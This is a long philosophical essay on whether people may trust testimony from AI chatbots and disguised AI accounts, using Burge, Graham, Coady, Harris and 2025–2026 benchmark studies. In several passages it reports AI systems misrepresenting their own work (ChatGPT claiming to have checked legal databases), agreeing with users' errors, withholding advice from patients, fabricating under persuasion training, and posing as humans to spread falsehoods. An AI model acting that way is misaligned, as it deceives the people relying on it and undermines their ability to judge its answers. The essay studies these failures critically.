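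### Computer proofs

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by reducing it to 1,834 cases and having a computer check them all, which no person could do by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that anyone who accepts the proof relies on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

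Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). His argument compares the computer with memory:

1. People may rely on a resource for reasoning, such as memory, without first showing that it is reliable.
2. A program that carries out a mathematician's reasoning is a resource of this kind.
3. So the mathematician may accept its result, unless there is reason to think that something has gone wrong.

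The comparison with memory makes the first premise attractive. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember that she has already proved a minor result, and carry on from there. She relies on her memory as part of her reasoning, without testing it empirically. If she had to test it first, she could never finish a proof.

Whether the argument extends to language models depends on the second premise. Appel and Haken's program checked the cases much as they would have, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which map it was checking and by what rule. The developers of a language model can describe how they trained it, but they generally cannot follow the steps it takes to reach an answer, so they cannot say that it is carrying out their reasoning for them. If the model has been right many times before, that is inductive evidence for its next answer, which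 is the kind of evidence Tymoczko thought we had for the four-colour theorem.

Mathematicians can get round this difficulty by having the model write its proof in a formal language and checking it with a simple program whose every step they understand. Burge's argument then applies to the checking program, and it no longer matters that nobody can follow how the model found the proof. The resident can't do this, because no program can work out from axioms whether the water in a particular street is safe.

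Burge later gave up the claim that testimony can give purely a priori warrant, meaning warrant that does not depend on the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he came to regard this claim as a large mistake because a hearer must first see or hear the words. He kept the Acceptance Principle and the argument for it.

### Why a rational speaker would tell the truth

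Even if a machine is rational, it may not be honest. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why Burge expected honesty even from rational people, since lying is often in the liar's interest. Burge's answer was that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be acting rationally overall, but is using reason against one of its functions. Burge remarked that "lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness", so when hearers see no sign that a speaker has something to gain, they may presume that the speaker's reason is working as it should.

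Graham thinks that Burge conflates two functions. Reason may well have the function of giving each of us an accurate picture of the world, whatever we would like to believe, but it does not follow that my reason has the function of giving you one. Asserting something is an action, and we choose actions by weighing what we want. In a comparison Graham borrows from David Owens, Phillip is irrational in at least one respect because he believes something against the evidence for comfort, while Susan, who would like both a walk and a nap and decides on the nap, is not irrational at all. Graham suspects that a person who weighs the options and decides to lie is more like Susan.

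An AI system could fit this description exactly. Suppose an operator instructs a capable model to persuade the town that its water is unsafe. The model might represent the water company's test results accurately, reason well about which residents are likely to worry, and write ten convincing posts that are false. Better reasoning would make the posts more convincing. Burge would call the operator's purpose a special interest, which cancels the presumption of honesty once the resident knows about it, but the resident sees only the posts and so doesn't know the operator's purpose.

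Graham's other objection concerns perception. Much of what people tell us is what they have seen for themselves, so their statements can be reliable only if their perception is. Burge once held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions, but he no longer believed this by 2003. Graham uses Alvin Goldman's distinction between processes that are reliable without qualification and processes that are reliable only if their inputs are. Memory and deduction belong to the second kind, since they produce true beliefs from true ones but also carry errors forward. A chatbot that answers from documents is likewise reliable only if its inputs are. It has not tested the town's water itself, so its answer is probably right if it uses a good laboratory report, but if it uses the ten posts, it will probably repeat them.

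Graham still does not reject the Acceptance Principle. He agrees that people are reliably sincere in normal conditions, but he doubts that this follows from the nature of reason and considers whether it depends instead on contingent facts about human social life. If it does, we cannot assume that machines are reliably sincere just because they can reason.

Burge holds that we are entitled to a belief if it comes from an ability that is working properly and is reliable in normal conditions. Graham takes normal conditions to be those in which the ability took shape. For understanding speech, these include the conditions in which language evolved and those in which each of us learned to talk. People who leave those conditions without realising it keep their entitlement. Even a brain in a vat, fed imaginary conversations, would keep it. So the resident who reads ten machine-written posts, and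 has no reason to suspect that a machine wrote them, is entitled to believe them.

This protects the resident from blame but doesn't ensure that the posts are true. The protection also lasts only while the resident has no reason to think that conditions have changed, and knowing that machines write many of the posts could be such a reason. For children who learn to talk partly from chatbots, machines may one day be part of normal conditions. Their entitlement to believe machines would then depend on how truthful those early chatbots were.

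### Could most reports be false?

Coady's argument turns on what it takes to understand a language. It draws on Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret other people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. It can be set out like this:

1. To learn or interpret a language, people must be able to match what speakers say with how things are.
2. If most reports were false, nobody could find those matches.
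3. People do learn and interpret languages.
4. So most reports are not false, and hearers may presume that a given report is true.

Coady attacks Hume's view that only experience tells us that testimony tends to be true. If Hume is right, experience could have shown that testimony and reality are unrelated. Coady asks us to imagine Martians who seem to be making reports, but whose statements observers can see are regularly false. He asks what reason we would have to think that they were reporting anything.

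Adler gives two replies. The first is that Davidson's reasoning guarantees that people are mostly right about things they rarely state, like the existence of the earth or the sum of two and two. People usually tell hearers things the hearers don't already know, and they are more likely to be wrong about those. The second is that Hume can accept that a practice of testimony would die out if most testimony were false, and still hold that we learn from experience that testimony is mostly true. Similarly, people would stop building private swimming pools if nobody were rich, but we learn from experience, not from the concept of a pool, that pool owners tend to have money.

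The argument has a further gap when applied to machines, because its second premise is about a whole community's reports, including those from which people learn what words mean. The resident learned the word "water" from people who mostly used it truthfully, and could now understand a chatbot even if everything it said about water were false. Machines' reports would themselves need to be mostly true only if people learning a language heard little besides those reports.

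Davidson's argument does give some support to a chatbot's ordinary statements. If people could not have a language without being right about most everyday things, then their writing should be mostly right about those things, and so should a model that has learned from it. The resident could reasonably presume that a chatbot is right when it states that water boils when heated. But a statement that the town's water is safe this week is an informative claim, and according to Adler, Davidson's reasoning does not justify presuming that such claims are true, even when a person makes them.

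### Trust that cannot be checked

Another defence of default trust starts from the fact that we cannot check everything at once. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) describes an account associated with Crispin Wright, on which "people are generally trustworthy" is a cornerstone, meaning a proposition that underlies so much of our thinking that any evidence for it would already assume it. Wright holds that we are entitled to accept cornerstones without evidence. The argument runs:

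1. Ordinary social reasoning depends on the assumption that people are generally trustworthy.
2. Nobody can support this assumption with evidence without relying on it.
3. We are rationally entitled to accept assumptions of this kind without evidence.
4. So we are entitled to accept that people are generally trustworthy.

The corresponding assumption about chatbots fails at the second step. The resident can compare a chatbot's answers with laboratory reports, textbooks and the experience of neighbours. This takes a good deal of trust in people but none in chatbots, so the reasoning is not circular, and people have less excuse for trusting chatbots without such evidence. This difference between people and chatbots could shrink if chatbots came to write the laboratory summaries and textbooks as well, because anyone checking a chatbot would then have to trust other chatbots.

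Richard Foley's argument from self-trust also seems to favour people over machines. I rely on my own abilities, and other people have similar abilities and live in similar surroundings, so it would be inconsistent to trust myself and not them. Adler notes that the claim of similarity is empirical. It is obviously true of a neighbour, who can see, smell and taste the water as I can. A chatbot may have learned from the same books as the neighbour, but it can't perceive the water, and it makes some mistakes that no neighbour would make.

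### What communication is for

A different kind of argument, which Graham has developed in other work, starts from the function of our ability to understand and accept what people tell us. In outline:

1. An ability has the function of producing a certain effect if it has persisted because it produced that effect often enough.
2. The human ability to understand and accept statements has persisted because it gave hearers true beliefs.
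3. So its function is to give hearers true beliefs.
4. In normal conditions, it does this reliably.
5. Beliefs have warrant when they come from an ability that has this function, is reliable in normal conditions and is working properly.
6. So beliefs that people form by accepting statements have warrant, unless there is a defeater.

The fourth premise does not follow from the third, as Graham himself points out in criticising Burge. Something can persist because it works occasionally. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give false alarms more often than not, but it survives because a rabbit that runs needlessly loses little, whereas one that misses a fox dies. So we cannot infer how often people were right from the fact that believing them was good for our ancestors.

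*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Dan Sperber and colleagues, questions the second premise. Speakers can often gain by misleading their hearers. If hearers had accepted everything, speakers would have exploited them, and in time hearers would no longer have benefited from listening. The paper concludes that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess the speaker's competence and goodwill, and others compare what the speaker says with what the hearer already believes. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd, where people can move without worrying about collisions only because everyone is watching where they are going, mostly without noticing it.

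If this is right, acceptance has persisted in combination with a filter, and may never have been reliable without it. This brings the functional argument close to Fricker's requirement that hearers stay alert. Levine's finding that people are barely better than chance at spotting lies does not necessarily conflict with this, because participants in those experiments had to judge messages on the spot. Outside the laboratory, hearers often know something about the speaker or the subject, so they have more information for deciding what to accept.

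Hearers can understand a machine as well as they understand a person, but the filter may work less well. A model's output may show no signs of malice, nervousness or self-interest, even when its operator has all three. Checking the content is also harder, because developers train models to produce text that people would plausibly write. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* calls it "Epistemia" when plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. A hearer who rejects only what sounds implausible will accept most of what a good model produces, including its mistakes.

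Hearers who know the subject are better protected. A water engineer would notice an impossible lead reading in any of the ten posts, whoever or whatever wrote it. People can also learn which sources to doubt. Adler mentions that experience teaches us not to extend default trust to used-car salesmen, and that young children already trust some speakers more than others. People can learn the same about particular chatbots, but they will need time and feedback.

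### What speakers stand to lose

The reputation argument is the most down-to-earth of the group:

1. When people discover that a speaker has said something false, they trust that speaker less.
2. Speakers want others to trust them.
3. So speakers usually have a reason to be truthful and careful.
4. So hearers may expect a statement to be true, unless something suggests that this speaker has a stronger reason to mislead.

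Adler lists reputation among several background facts that make testimony reliable. He suggests that even gossip columnists would probably lose their jobs if the parts readers can easily check were not mostly accurate. The pressure is stronger in science, where researchers can build a reputation by exposing a rival's error. He concedes that in a large community, few people learn that a particular statement was false. A reductionist can accept all this, since it comes from observation. The argument supports default trust as a sensible policy based on what we know about people.

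Harris (2023), in *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, calls an account a fake person if a human troll or a program runs it under an invented human identity. Someone who uses an obvious pseudonym is not a fake person. Harris argues that inventing an identity "plausibly removes whatever default basis there is for trust", because the person responsible loses nothing when others catch the account in a falsehood. The first premise may still be true of the account, but the damage no longer reaches anyone who could have chosen to be more careful. A worried employee of the water company might have good reason to post anonymously. Harris allows for such cases but observes that people who need protection can usually hide who they are without inventing somebody else.

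The obvious objection is that a fake account needs credibility to be useful. An operator who wants to frighten the town about its water might have the "mother of two on the next street" post accurately about bin collections for months beforehand. Harris accepts this, but replies that the account will still mislead people on the one subject its operator cares about. An account may also gain credibility with people who are already misinformed by repeating their errors. And readers seldom look at an account's record. They go by its profile picture, biography and number of followers, which an operator can fake, and an operator whose account loses credibility can start another.

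His reply works against disguised AI speakers, but a chatbot that operates openly under a product name is different because its developer has a reputation that millions of users can damage. The company deploying the chatbot may also have legal obligations. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

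Reputation and liability affect a chatbot's statements less directly than a neighbour's. A neighbour who is unsure about the water may think twice before posting, for fear of looking foolish. A company has to influence its chatbot's answers in advance, by training, testing and restricting the system, and it will concentrate on mistakes that many customers notice or that lead to lawsuits. It may never learn of a wrong answer about the water in one small town. It can also keep customers happy with pleasant but wrong answers, as long as they don't find out that the answers are wrong.

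### Training in place of reason, function and reputation

For AI systems, training is probably the best substitute for a speaker's rationality, evolved function or concern for reputation. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. They then adjust it by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

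These methods support trust to different degrees. A model that only predicts text will repeat a common mistake as readily as a common truth, because people write both. Training for approval makes a model more accurate on subjects where the raters can recognise a good answer. Where they can't, it may teach the model to sound confident or to agree with the user. Training for accuracy comes closest to the function that Burge assigned to reason, which is to present the truth regardless of what anyone wants to hear. However, developers can use it only where they can check the answers.

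On Graham's account of functions, a chatbot's answers about water have the function of being true if developers kept the behaviour that produces them because it had produced true answers. If developers kept it because users liked the answers, the answers have the function of pleasing users. They could also have both functions, and nobody could tell from a single answer which one it served. Even a system whose function is to give true answers might do so unreliably, for the same reason that the rabbit's danger detector is unreliable.

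Discussing AI systems' reports about their own inner states, Petruzella writes that "no training regime leaves testimony untainted". This is a serious problem for those reports because there is little to compare them with. It matters less for a chatbot's statements about water, since chemists can test the water and see whether training has made the chatbot more or less accurate.

Training differs from the grounds that Burge offered because a post doesn't show how a developer trained the model or what instructions an operator later gave it. Anyone who reads the post can see that it is intelligible, so if intelligibility were a good enough sign of truth, the reader would need to know nothing else. To rely on the model's training, the resident must first find out about it. The resident is then giving a reason for trusting this particular source, which is what reductionists ask for.

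### Whether to extend the presumption to machines

There is still a good case for extending default trust to machines. People trust one another by default partly because they have no time to check what they are told, and they have no more time to check what a chatbot tells them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that it may be better to trust chatbots' output than other people's testimony, since some chatbots are trained on large bodies of text and some can draw on sources such as Wikipedia. Chatbots also lack some of the motives that lead people to spread falsehoods, such as grudges or the pleasure that Hume's gossips take in being first with the news. Default trust gives way to contrary evidence, so extending it to chatbots would not commit anyone to believing them despite known errors.

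Trusting a machine does not require first settling whether it has a mind. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) bases trust on competence and "audience-orientation", or responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on a source. It applies both conditions to AI systems without attributing beliefs or intentions to them. A chatbot might satisfy both if it gives well-supported answers and warns the parents of a newborn about nitrate levels that matter less to other adults.

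But these are reasons for trusting systems that have certain qualities, and the hearer has to know which systems those are. This fits DuVall's (2026) conclusion in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions, but not as a credible ordinary testifier, whether we follow reductionists, anti-reductionists or those who, like Lackey, combine the two. We normally accept someone as an expert because of specific evidence, such as qualifications or a record of success, whereas we believe a stranger who tells us the time without any such evidence. Language models may therefore qualify for trust when we have evidence about them, but not without it.

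If hearers are entitled to trust strangers by default, it is because of what nearly all people have in common. Almost any adult can see and remember, has lived among others who expect the truth, and would be embarrassed to be caught lying. A hearer can presume all this about someone they have never met. AI systems have much less in common with one another. One post could come from a model that its developer carefully trained for accuracy, and another in the same fluent style from a model that its operator instructed to lie. Both could even come from the same model under different instructions. A presumption in favor of trusting AI speakers in general would have to cover both posts.

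People could still adopt a narrower presumption, for instance that a well-known chatbot is usually right about basic water chemistry when nobody has told it to mislead. As with default trust in daily life, the resident would not need to investigate every answer. But this presumption would rest on evidence about that chatbot, so the resident would have to give it up if the evidence changed. It would also not help with an unlabelled post on the forum, because the resident does not know whether an AI system wrote it, which system it was, or what instructions it had.

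## Reasons for believing a speaker known to be an AI system

Suppose the resident asks a well-known chatbot about the tap water, and it answers that lead and nitrate were within the legal limits in October. A reductionist would ask for evidence that this chatbot is reliable on this sort of question. We quickly pick up such evidence about a human stranger from how they talk and what they seem to know, but most of these signs are much weaker evidence of a chatbot's reliability.

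### Familiar ways of judging a source

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) examines five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online. They consider the source's authority, its style and the claim's plausibility, check the source against what they already know, and compare it with other sources. The paper's examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, but people still use these methods.

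Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority. In his view, it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world, so it produces sentences whether or not they are true. He cites two lawyers who submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Magnus considers the objection that researchers found evidence that a model trained on records of the board game Othello represented the board internally. He replies that this model had seen only Othello games, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and essays on Shakespeare's play. This reply shows that a chatbot's representation of the world may be unreliable, but we can measure how unreliable it is. Many chatbots can also now search databases,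 so a user who asks whether a case exists may get an answer based on a search.

Style is normally a useful sign of knowledge because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics along the way. But developers train chatbots to produce text that resembles expert writing, so a chatbot can have the style without the knowledge. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a chatbot writes equally well when it is right and when it is wrong, the ratio is 1, and the quality of the writing should not change the resident's opinion. A confident tone is a weak sign for the same reason. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* cites research in which models often said they were highly confident whether or not they were right.

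Checking whether a chatbot's answer is plausible can show that it is wrong, but not that it is right. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can see is wrong from the thesis's name. But a plausible answer deserves less credit from a chatbot than from a person, because a person usually indicates when they are guessing.

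Checking a source against what you already know works well with people, since it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ended exactly where yours did. Magnus found that this check could mislead with ChatGPT. When he asked directly about a lesser-known thesis related to inductive risk, ChatGPT said it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it answered well but then often described the thesis wrongly. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have gained confidence in ChatGPT just before it made that error.

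Comparing sources takes time, and Magnus asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources also needs the chatbot. Consulting several chatbots helps only to the extent that they are independent.

He also doubts that an error rate for "chatbots" would mean much, because the rate depends on the system, the date, the subject and the wording of the question. That is a good reason to want narrower statistics, which a local reductionist such as Fricker would also ask for.

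### Competence, calibration and candour

A chatbot can be reliable or unreliable in several ways, each of which requires different evidence. Competence is how often it is right about a given kind of question. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are true. (Magnus uses "calibration" to mean checking a source against what one already knows.) Candour is whether its answers include what the user needs to judge them. For example, a candid answer about water safety would mention that the latest test was a year old. A system can be candid in this sense without having sincere intentions.

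A competent AI system may still be poorly calibrated or withhold information it could give. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* discusses MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark that tests whether models can identify questions for which none of the available answers is correct. Models that did well on standard medical questions were not reliably good at this. Another benchmark, IatroBench, presented five models with 22 clinical cases, each worded once as a patient's question and once as a physician's, with the same clinical facts. The models gave fuller guidance when the user appeared to be a physician. In one case, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received only a generic referral. The models could evidently produce the advice, and the patient had no way of knowing that they had left it out.

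The best evidence of competence is a record of correct answers on the same subject, preferably from tests that the developer did not run. Assessing calibration requires comparing the system's stated confidence with its accuracy over many answers. Evidence of candour includes citations that support the claims they accompany, corrections of a user's mistaken assumptions, and a developer or operator with little to gain from misleading people.

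Citations are useful only if somebody checks them. Researchers tested three commercial legal research tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers. Some citations led to real cases that did not support the claim. Invented cases are easy to expose, but catching these errors requires reading the case and understanding the law.

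### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures competence together with one aspect of calibration in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Models may decline to answer. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions that it gets wrong, rather than answering partially or not at all. The net score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, so a model that is right and wrong equally often scores zero.

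In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. So when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. This hallucination rate was only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but a model could achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate is not evidence of knowledge. Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on an earlier version, which still included questions that have since become too easy.

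Models also improved on medical topics over a similar period. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models in conversations about stroke care and counted hallucinations, critical mistakes and minor faults. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 made none of these errors.

Chatbots did much worse on practical questions about the American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot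 one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Other reports from that autumn gave higher figures. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported basic error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that major models failed 57% of financial questions.

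These results are compatible because the studies asked different questions and used different standards for counting an answer as wrong. The resident's question about the water is more like a question about a voting deadline than one about stroke care, because the answer is local, it changes, and few people have written about it.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Claude ranks first on the test of general knowledge but had the highest reported error rate on voting. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, but the subjects differ enough to explain much of the gap. A model can learn the causes of lead poisoning from thousands of texts, but to report this month's lead readings in one town, it has to find the right document and determine that it is current.

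A track record may also stop applying when the developer updates the model. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level. When the new model lacked the correct answer, it was less likely to decline to answer. The Decoder reports a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which scored seven points higher than its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. A user who had learned from experience that the old version tended to decline in such cases would have trusted the new one too much.

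The same product name sometimes covers more than one model. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a message, its system can send that message to a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June 2026 that this happened in about 8% of its tasks for Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions. The resident may therefore have evidence about one model and receive an answer from another.

Chatbots' answers vary from day to day even without a known update. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored their answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The UK's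 Open Data Institute (ODI) also found very high variance in answers about public services, with a "long tail" of bad ones. The resident therefore cannot tell from an average score whether today's answer is a bad one.

An AI system's accuracy also depends on the wording or setting of a question. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the test conditions changed. The most useful record of accuracy would therefore be recent, concern similar questions, and come from the product as people use it.

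### Agreement with users and training to persuade

A test of factual knowledge may miss a chatbot's tendency to go along with whatever the user already believes. If the resident asks how long to boil the water to remove nitrate, a chatbot that recommends ten minutes has accepted a dangerous mistake, because boiling concentrates nitrate instead of removing it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a similar problem is likely when people without lawyers describe their cases to a chatbot, which may base its advice on their misunderstanding of the law. The paper predicts this problem but does not measure it.

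Full Fact's tests suggest that the risk depends on the kind of false belief. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, in some cases even after it had published corrections. But in its ten-week test, no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. Chatbots may be less likely to repeat those falsehoods because reliable sources have discussed them for longer, whereas a new rumour about one town's water would not have been covered this way.

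An operator may also want a chatbot to change users' minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They measured how much people's opinions changed and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the models' instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects.

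Where the methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. According to LSE, where one of the researchers works, the most persuasive arguments were dense with facts and evidence. This doesn't show that the false claims made the arguments persuasive, since a model pushed to supply more and more facts may run out of true ones. Either way, the resident can't take an answer full of figures as a sign of care, because a model trained to persuade would produce one too.

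Later work suggests that developers can reduce this loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased bad behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. When the researchers guided the model's choice of strategy, started from a stronger model and included honesty in the reward, both behaviour and persuasiveness could improve.

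The resident therefore has reason to ask what the chatbot's operator wants. A water company may fear lawsuits over wrong answers, but it also wants to reassure its customers, so the resident should check whether the chatbot has left out a bad test result.

### How much users trust chatbots

Frequent chatbot users tend to trust chatbots more than the general public does. YouGov found that among Britons who use AI for fact-finding every day, 43% rated it six or higher out of ten for trustworthiness, the same share as for broadsheet newspapers. One in nine of these daily users said they had never known it to hallucinate. In a survey by the consumer organisation Which?, reported by TechRound, nearly half of those who searched the web with AI, and 65% of frequent users, trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent. But ChatGPT, the tool respondents used most, came second from last in Which?'s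 own tests.

For comparison, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found at least one major problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about current events, according to Pivot to AI's *AI gets 45% of news wrong*. The surveys and the tests covered different questions, so the difference between their figures does not measure users' overconfidence. A better study would ask users how sure they are of particular answers and then check those answers.

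Still, there is reason to expect overconfidence, because people seem to adjust their trust to the errors they notice. Someone who never checks an answer will notice few errors and may conclude that there are few. In YouGov's survey, 21% of fact-finding users who often encountered hallucinations gave AI a score of six or more, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never did, although some may have noticed more errors because they were already suspicious. People also follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

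Trusting a chatbot may still be no worse than the alternative. A resident who does not ask one may well search the web and find the ten forum posts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports similar gains from both methods.

### Two tests of trustworthiness

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google propose three requirements for AI systems that people rely on for knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

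To demonstrate competence, a system would have to meet agreed standards in each subject in expert-supervised tests before wide release. It should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should reconsider what it states about the Catholic Church's views.

Falsifiability means that others can find out where a conclusion is wrong. The system should supply its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would make its conclusion no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached, so an explanation is useful only if it reflects how the model got to its conclusion.

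Virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to look for contrary evidence. The proposal concerns what systems do, whatever their inner states. It acknowledges that current models are often overconfident and that their honesty is brittle, and it argues that trustworthy systems need supporting institutions.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (August 2026) sets conditions on the relationship between a particular user and a particular answer. It takes accuracy for granted and adds three requirements. Epistemic humility requires the system to communicate its limits in a way the user can act on, and to keep doing so when the user asks for reassurance. Epistemic access requires that the user be able to inspect the evidence, see why the system chose it, and challenge the answer. Resistance to epistemic injustice requires the system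 not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they seem to be, as happened to the patient who received only a referral.

A system must reach an adequate level on all three, because a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Perfect citations would not help a resident if the chatbot dismissed their report of brown water because they are not an engineer. An overall trust score could therefore hide the failure that matters to a particular user.

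The August framework is closer to reductionism, because its test is whether this user has adequate grounds for relying on this answer. A chatbot might meet the Google researchers' requirements in the laboratory while the resident sees none of the evidence. But the framework offers no scoring method and does not specify how much humility or access is enough. More warnings are not always better. One system for policy research at first declined 40–70% of questions because it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and its users took the refusals to mean that it was not very capable. Once it had over 4,000 reports and declined fewer than 10%, users could take a refusal to mean that the evidence was missing.

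### What an ordinary user can check

The resident cannot run expert-supervised tests or measure calibration over hundreds of answers, but can apply parts of both frameworks to this answer. The resident can ask which report the figures come from, then open it and check whether it covers the right supply area and month and the substances that the posters mention. The resident can also ask what evidence would change the answer. If the chatbot claims to have checked something but cannot produce a source, the resident has some reason to doubt its candour.

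Not everyone can interpret what they find. A table of nitrate readings is easier to follow than a court judgment, but the resident still has to know which limit applies, and may not realise that a relevant test is missing. People ask chatbots partly to avoid this work, so they are unlikely to do it for every answer. They could do it only when a lot depends on the answer, such as when deciding what to give a baby to drink.

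Magnus might ask what the chatbot contributed if the resident reads the report anyway. The chatbot found the report, which might have taken the resident an hour, and may have explained the units. A resident who reads the report relies on the chatbot much less, because they can check its summary against the text. But the report is also testimony, since the resident did not take the samples and has to trust the laboratory.

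### Trusting the testers

Someone who trusts a chatbot because of tests published by Full Fact or Artificial Analysis is relying on the testers' word. A strict reductionist would say this isn't enough, because reasons for trusting testimony must eventually rest on something other than testimony. Almost nobody could meet that standard for a doctor or a chemist either, since we usually learn about their qualifications from other people. If we accept such evidence about human experts, we can't reject it for chatbots just because it is second-hand.

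Moving the trust to testers can also improve the resident's position, because there are far fewer testers than answers and a bad test would damage a tester's reputation. Testers' work is also partly open to inspection. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so a sceptical reader could put some of the questions to a chatbot. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, which guards against developers training a model on the test. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, so there is little sign that models had simply memorised the public ones. Testers' interests matter too. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release, which gave Artificial Analysis early access and a relationship it might want to keep.

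Trusting an AI system because of its scores is circular when AI systems do the grading. In the IatroBench study, a physician judged some answers harmful because they withheld information, but an AI grader found no such harm in 73% of them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that automated similarity measures understated the differences that human judges saw between models by a factor of up to 28. If a chatbot and its grader overlook the same problem, the resident can't learn about it from a good score. Human experts need to check at least a sample of the grades, and the resident needs to know that they did.

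## Believing a speaker who may or may not be human

The resident can look up how often a well-known chatbot is right, but nobody publishes accuracy figures for ten strangers on a town forum, any of whom could be an AI posing as a person.

### Three threats from fake persons

Harris counts disguised AI speakers as "fake persons", along with human trolls who use invented identities. On the usual view, you know something only if you believe it, it is true, and your belief has warrant. Harris argues that fake persons can interfere with each condition.

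Fake accounts pose what Harris calls a deceptive threat when they cause false beliefs. The obvious case is a fake neighbour who persuades a resident that safe water is unsafe. But fake accounts can also mislead people without posting anything false. If an operator has hundreds of accounts share a genuine article about old lead pipes, readers may conclude that the whole town is worried. Harris describes this as fake higher-order evidence. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how good other evidence is, and here the shares suggest that many people have read the article and found it convincing. Harris also imagines a man called Tim, who has never heard of bots and mistakes the ones he meets online every day for people. Tim reasonably concludes that people are much less sensible than they really are.

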